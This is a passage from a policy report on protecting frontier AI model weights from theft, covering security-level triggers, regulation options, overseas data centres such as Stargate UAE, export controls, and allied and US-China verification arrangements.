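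A trigger based on capability fits the danger better. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives an example in its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The template's imaginary developer must reach SL3 before building a model that can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. METR doesn't present this as a recommendation, but if it were law, it would surely apply to the leading labs today, and those the *Financial Times* put "just below" SL3 would be breaking it.

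The difficulty is timing, because nobody can build SL4 in a month, and OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the company's highest danger level for hacking less than a month after suspecting it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, therefore prefers thresholds based on computing power, since a lab knows how much it will use before training starts. A law could also use forecasts. Labs that sign the EU code already have to estimate when their models will reach the next tier of risk, and a law could require them to start building SL4 three years before that date. Labs would be tempted to forecast late dates, so a regulator should be able to substitute its own forecast.

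Belfield also suggests letting companies amass large numbers of advanced chips only if they follow the rules. Even a rich lab couldn't ignore this penalty, and it would work on start-ups and hyperscalers alike, since none of them can train a frontier model without chips.

Tests by attack teams are the best way to prevent box-ticking, because they measure whether someone can get in. Since January 2025 the EU has required its most important financial companies to undergo realistic test attacks at least every three years, and it lets several of them share a test of a common technology supplier. The same arrangement would suit labs that share a hyperscaler. A law would have to limit what the attackers may touch and require tests more often than every three years, since labs release several generations of models in that time. Passing would show only that one team failed to get in, which is weak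 evidence that a lab meets SL5 unless the government supplies its own hackers.

Liability has the advantage of leaving the choice of defences to the lab, but it may be too weak an incentive. In the earlier example, the upgrade would save other people $3.6 billion on average, so victims would have to win full compensation in at least 18% of cases to supply the missing $640 million. They would first have to learn that a theft had happened, then prove that the thief used that model to harm them. For secret thefts by states, 18% looks optimistic. A start-up worth $1 billion also can't lose more than that, so an 18-point cut in the risk would save it at most $180 million, far less than the upgrade costs.

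Security conditions on government purchases are the quickest to introduce, because the White House or the Pentagon can do much of this without a new law. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* predicts that NIST's draft on data centres will eventually make its way into federal contracts. Such conditions work better on hosts than on labs, because the hosts' contracts are larger. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. The contracts the Pentagon offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 were worth up to $200 million each, too little to pay for a $1 billion upgrade.

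A combination of designs looks better than any single one. Congress could require roughly SL3 now from every frontier developer and its hosts, checked by testers the labs don't choose. It could also require them to start building SL4 well before their models are expected to automate AI research. Gekker and colleagues thought SL3 would take about a year, so requiring it isn't unreasonable even for a start-up, which could rent space that already complies. The law shouldn't require SL5 until the government is ready to supply its share of the security.

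California and New York could fix their reporting rules without waiting for any of this. If they removed the condition that someone must have died or been injured, labs would have to report every theft of weights they discovered, which would barely hinder research.

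## What happens when data centres or competitors are in other countries?

An American regulator can fine an American lab wherever it operates, but has no authority over who guards a data centre in Abu Dhabi. Once a lab copies its model weights to a foreign site, the host country's police can enter with a local warrant, and its intelligence service can recruit technicians on its own territory.

Vetting staff is also harder abroad. Allied governments often accept one another's security clearances for classified contracts, but only under agreements that don't cover a private company's background checks. Nearly nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are foreigners, so a thorough check on a technician there may depend on records in India or Pakistan that the lab can't see. Each extra site also adds risk. If every site had a 1% chance a year of losing the weights, the chance that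 at least one of 20 sites would lose them in a year would be 18%.

Law and electricity are better reasons than distance to accept the danger of running AI models abroad. Distance matters little because a message takes about a fifth of a second to travel from Abu Dhabi to Virginia and back, while a model may take many seconds to answer. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a think-tank study based on a visit in late 2024, notes that health data has to stay in the UAE unless the government allows otherwise. Most leading cloud and AI companies also found building there at least as attractive as building in the US, provided that the US government kept approving chip exports quickly. A lab can limit the danger by keeping its best model at home, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

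War is another risk. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) reports that strikes in March damaged two of Amazon's data centre zones in the UAE, and that in September Amazon said it couldn't restore data held only in one zone. A lab has other copies of its weights, so the bigger risk is that someone steals the drives after the guards flee. Encrypting the weights protects them if the keys are stored elsewhere.

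### Who controls Stargate UAE?

The UAE is the best test of overseas security because it hosts very large American projects and some of the terms are public. The biggest is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that needs about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. According to Gulf News' *Stargate UAE*, the Emirati AI company G42 builds it, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI expected the first fifth to open in 2026.

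The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, controls G42, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. G42 has a strong reason not to steal from the companies it hosts, since it would lose its supply of American chips. The same argument made a theft by Amazon look unlikely, but G42, unlike Amazon, has the same boss as a country's security services. CSIS says G42 also reportedly absorbed much of DarkMatter, a state-controlled company that had hacked journalists and activists.

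| | What is public | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | G42 builds the site; the national security adviser controls G42 | Whether G42 will become an American company, and what that would mean |
| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle run the cluster; Cisco supplies network security | Who employs the guards and technicians, and who may enter alone |
| Protection | Staff screening, access controls and constant logging, on NIST principles | Which controls apply, and which class of attacker they should stop |
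| Inspection | A US export officer in the UAE works with local authorities against smuggling | Whether anyone checks how well the site protects weights |
| Use | Answering users' requests, among other things | Which models will run there, and who will hold the keys |

The protection terms come from G42, which calls its secure computing framework a "gold standard" and says both governments guided its development. The controls include "NIST SP 800-53 principles", which is a weaker claim than saying that they meet a list of controls. G42 also intends to verify where its American chips are and track what they are used for. This would help to catch smugglers, but someone could still copy the weights off a chip without moving it.

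The CSIS team toured a smaller data centre that G42 and its subsidiary Khazna had built for Microsoft. It looked consistent with normal American commercial practice, though the visitors couldn't fully verify that and doubted that commercial controls would stop a state. The UAE government paid some of their travel costs, but this doesn't seem to have made them uncritical. Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* reports that G42 hired US defence contractors to attack its defences. G42 also monitors everything inside its facilities in real time, which should help it notice intruders but can also let it learn a lot about the companies using those facilities.

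A binding agreement between Microsoft and G42 requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards for cybersecurity, physical security and checking customers. Microsoft's public account of the agreement lists these topics but doesn't give the requirements. Microsoft runs OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on its chips in the UAE, so copies of some of their weights are presumably already there.

### What US export licences demand

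The US can't directly regulate a data centre in the UAE, but it can block chip shipments to it, or allow them only under security conditions. In 2024, Microsoft's export licence for one UAE site required the company to keep out staff from countries under a US arms embargo, including China, according to Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024).

That autumn the Commerce Department also created a scheme for approving foreign data centres. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains that four departments would review each applicant, and that the host government might have to give assurances. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the conditions could include new physical and digital defences, and inspections by US officials. The scheme is probably the closest the US has come to a security regime for overseas AI sites.

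In its last month, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing rule for AI chip exports, which the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025. The Commerce Department withdrew a new draft rule in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), and Holland & Knight (2026) found no replacement by June. Many of the old rule's conditions survive in individual deals, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). For example, G42 and the Saudi company Humain had to accept "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to get chips. Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urges the department to publish those requirements.

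In July 2026 the US allowed Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies to receive advanced AI chips without a licence, under *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* in the Federal Register (2026). The rule contains no security standard for data centres, and a company that needs no licence has no licence conditions to meet. The unpublished parts of the two governments' 2025 agreement may include conditions, but outsiders can't check them. Saudi Arabia has only a licence, which the US can revoke for a particular product or user. This is less convenient for the Saudis but gives the US more control over security.

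The US government will soon have another chance to set terms, because G42's and Core42's licence-free access expires on 6 April 2027. If they haven't become "U.S. companies" by then, they'll have to apply to keep it. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) found that export lawyers don't know what the phrase requires. It could mean anything from registering in an American state to selling a majority stake.

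American ownership would be a poor substitute for security terms. It would let US courts demand G42's data, which would damage G42's business of selling computing beyond the reach of American law. But the site would still be in Abu Dhabi, with the same guards and police. It would be more useful to renew access only if an independent team rates the site at SL3, US officials can inspect it without notice, and the labs keep their keys outside the country.

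A lab could go further and ask the host country for a "digital embassy" to hold its weights. Since 2019, Estonia has kept copies of government databases in a Luxembourg data centre that local officials can't enter without Estonia's approval. Jesse Marks, a consultant quoted by EnterpriseAM, calls it "a big ask" for a host to accept sensitive computing that it can't see. The arrangement also depends on the host keeping its word, at least until labs can buy chips that protect their contents from whoever owns the building.

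### When an employee's passport counts as a border

Export law can also apply inside a lab's office. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In response, Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported.

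Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a customer who only sends questions to a model probably receives no controlled technology. An employee who works directly with the weights probably does. So the government could suddenly bar some of a lab's most important researchers from their own work because they are foreign, however well the lab has vetted them.

The essay also notes that the export category for model weights was part of Biden's abandoned rule. As a result, US policy covers the chips sent to Abu Dhabi in much more detail than the weights that run on them.

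### What do allies recognise?

Britain has done a lot to produce shared guidance. Its National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines for secure AI development with America's CISA in November 2023, and agencies from 18 countries endorsed them. The guidelines tell developers to protect their models but don't specify which attackers those protections should withstand. In January 2025 the British government added a voluntary code of practice, which the European standards body ETSI turned into a technical specification. Britain's AI Security Institute mainly tests what models can do and how well their safeguards work, and doesn't certify how well a lab guards its weights.

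The EU's code of practice places more demands on labs, but neither Britain nor the EU seems to accept another government's assessment of a lab's security, if only because no government publishes one.

Experience with other certificates isn't very encouraging. About 30 countries, including the US, Britain and Germany, accept one another's certificates for products such as firewalls under the Common Criteria scheme, but only up to a fairly basic level of testing. Some European countries accept higher levels from one another. Labs would want recognition for SL3 or SL4, where governments are much less willing to trust foreign testers. The EU has also struggled to agree on a single certificate for cloud services. Its cybersecurity agency published a first draft in 2020, and five years later member states still disagreed about whether the top level should exclude companies subject to foreign law,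 such as Amazon and Microsoft.

Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules, including what counts as evidence, so that they don't compete to be the most lenient. American and British inspectors could start modestly by assessing one hyperscaler's site together, with both governments accepting the result. G42 offers its own framework as a blueprint for the countries in Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains, but they would be unwise to let a data-centre owner write the standard for its own sites.

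### An allied project

Belfield has a much more ambitious plan, in which access to advanced chips rewards countries for joining. It adds three international institutions to national regulation:

| Institution | Steps | What it could do for security |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency | Test models; build up the network of national AI institutes; agree on safeguards; monitor them; try out inspections of data centres | Hold countries to common standards |
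| Secure Chips Agreement | Register every advanced chip; track and audit them; add security features to chips; tie imports to the agency's safeguards | Deny advanced chips to countries without certified regulation |
| US-led allied partnership | Agree on a pilot; run it; expand it if it works; absorb the remaining projects; negotiate with adversaries | Move frontier training to a few heavily protected sites |

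Chips are a good incentive because so few companies can supply them. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each good that nuclear exporters control has six to 59 manufacturers. The partnership would also suit SL5, since governments would have to shield and guard only a few sites.

Belfield concedes that the plan loses much of its appeal if developers stop needing enormous clusters, for instance because of better methods or training spread over many sites. If better methods keep halving the required computing power every eight months, a model that takes 80,000 chips today would take 10,000 in two years. The US has also weakened the incentive to join, because the UAE already gets chips without joining anything like this.

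Countries that share a secret project are exposed to spies among their partners' staff. The physicist Klaus Fuchs came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British team working on the atomic bomb. The Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy, but he passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. An allied AI project would need common vetting, and enclaves that limit each partner's staff to what they need.

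Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades. The pilot is the part most worth trying soon, and one or two close allies could join the small secure sites IFP has proposed.

An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wouldn't automatically protect model weights. The IAEA's inspectors mainly check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Each country is responsible for guarding its own material, and the agency sends experts to review that security only when the country invites them. The US invited them in 2013 and China in 2017, which suggests that rivals can accept outside advice on security if they control what the visitors see.

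### Could rivals stop treating each other as thieves?

Anthropic thinks that developers under a credible common safety regime needn't treat one another as threats to their model weights. Its concern in this part of its policy is whether a theft would make a catastrophe more likely, not whether developers would steal from each other. A developer that ran a stolen model under the same safety rules as its owner presumably wouldn't add much to that danger, although it would still have taken something very valuable.

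The regime would have to bind governments as well as companies. A Chinese lab could obey every rule while a Chinese intelligence service used a stolen American model to hack power stations, and an American agency could do the same with a Chinese model. Inspectors would therefore need to know about all large computing clusters, including secret ones, and check that nobody was using them for forbidden work.

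Inspectors could never find every copy of a model. A 2-terabyte model just about fits into the memory of one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and inspectors can't search a whole country for one server. Automating AI research would take many thousands of chips, whose power lines and cooling are much harder to hide. Inspection could therefore make Anthropic's claim roughly true for automating AI research, the use that matters most in a race, but not for hacking. Labs would still need strong defences against spies and against criminals, who haven't signed any agreement.

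Inspectors gain inside access, and one from a rival country may well work for its intelligence service. Belfield describes a method that reveals less, in which an auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the model.

From 1996 to 2002 the US, Russia and the IAEA worked on a similar idea for arms control. They wanted equipment that could confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium, but would show inspectors only a red or green light so that the weapon's design stayed secret. The engineers built prototypes, but the governments never put them into use. The owner has to trust that such a device isn't leaking secrets, while the inspector has to trust that the owner hasn't rigged it. One solution is to build several identical devices,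 pick one at random for the inspection and let each side take others apart.

Rivals should not inspect each other's defences in the same way, because an American inspector who found a security flaw in a Chinese lab's network might tell the NSA instead of the lab. Each government could check its own labs' defences, perhaps with experts from a neutral country, while rivals checked only how the other side used its chips. Fist and colleagues recommend developing verification technology now, before an agreement requires it.

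### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The US government already sets terms for Chinese buyers of chips. Since January 2026, it has considered exports of some AI chips to China case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Buyers must show the government that they have a system for following its conditions, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). These terms protect American interests and give China no right to inspect anything in return.

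A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai criticised the draft worldwide chip rule on similar grounds, calling its review process "a largely one-way transparency requirement". This is an academic view, not Beijing's official position, but Chinese officials would probably make the same objection to inspections that covered only Chinese sites.

The US and China also disagree about international institutions. In July 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai, but did not offer to open its own labs to inspectors. That September Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the US totally rejected efforts by international bodies to exert centralised control over AI.

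Neither government seems to have proposed joint rules for protecting weights. They might at least agree to warn each other if either learns that terrorists have stolen a model that can help design a biological weapon, since neither wants terrorists to have one. This wouldn't require inspections, and neither country would have to reveal how its labs guard their models.
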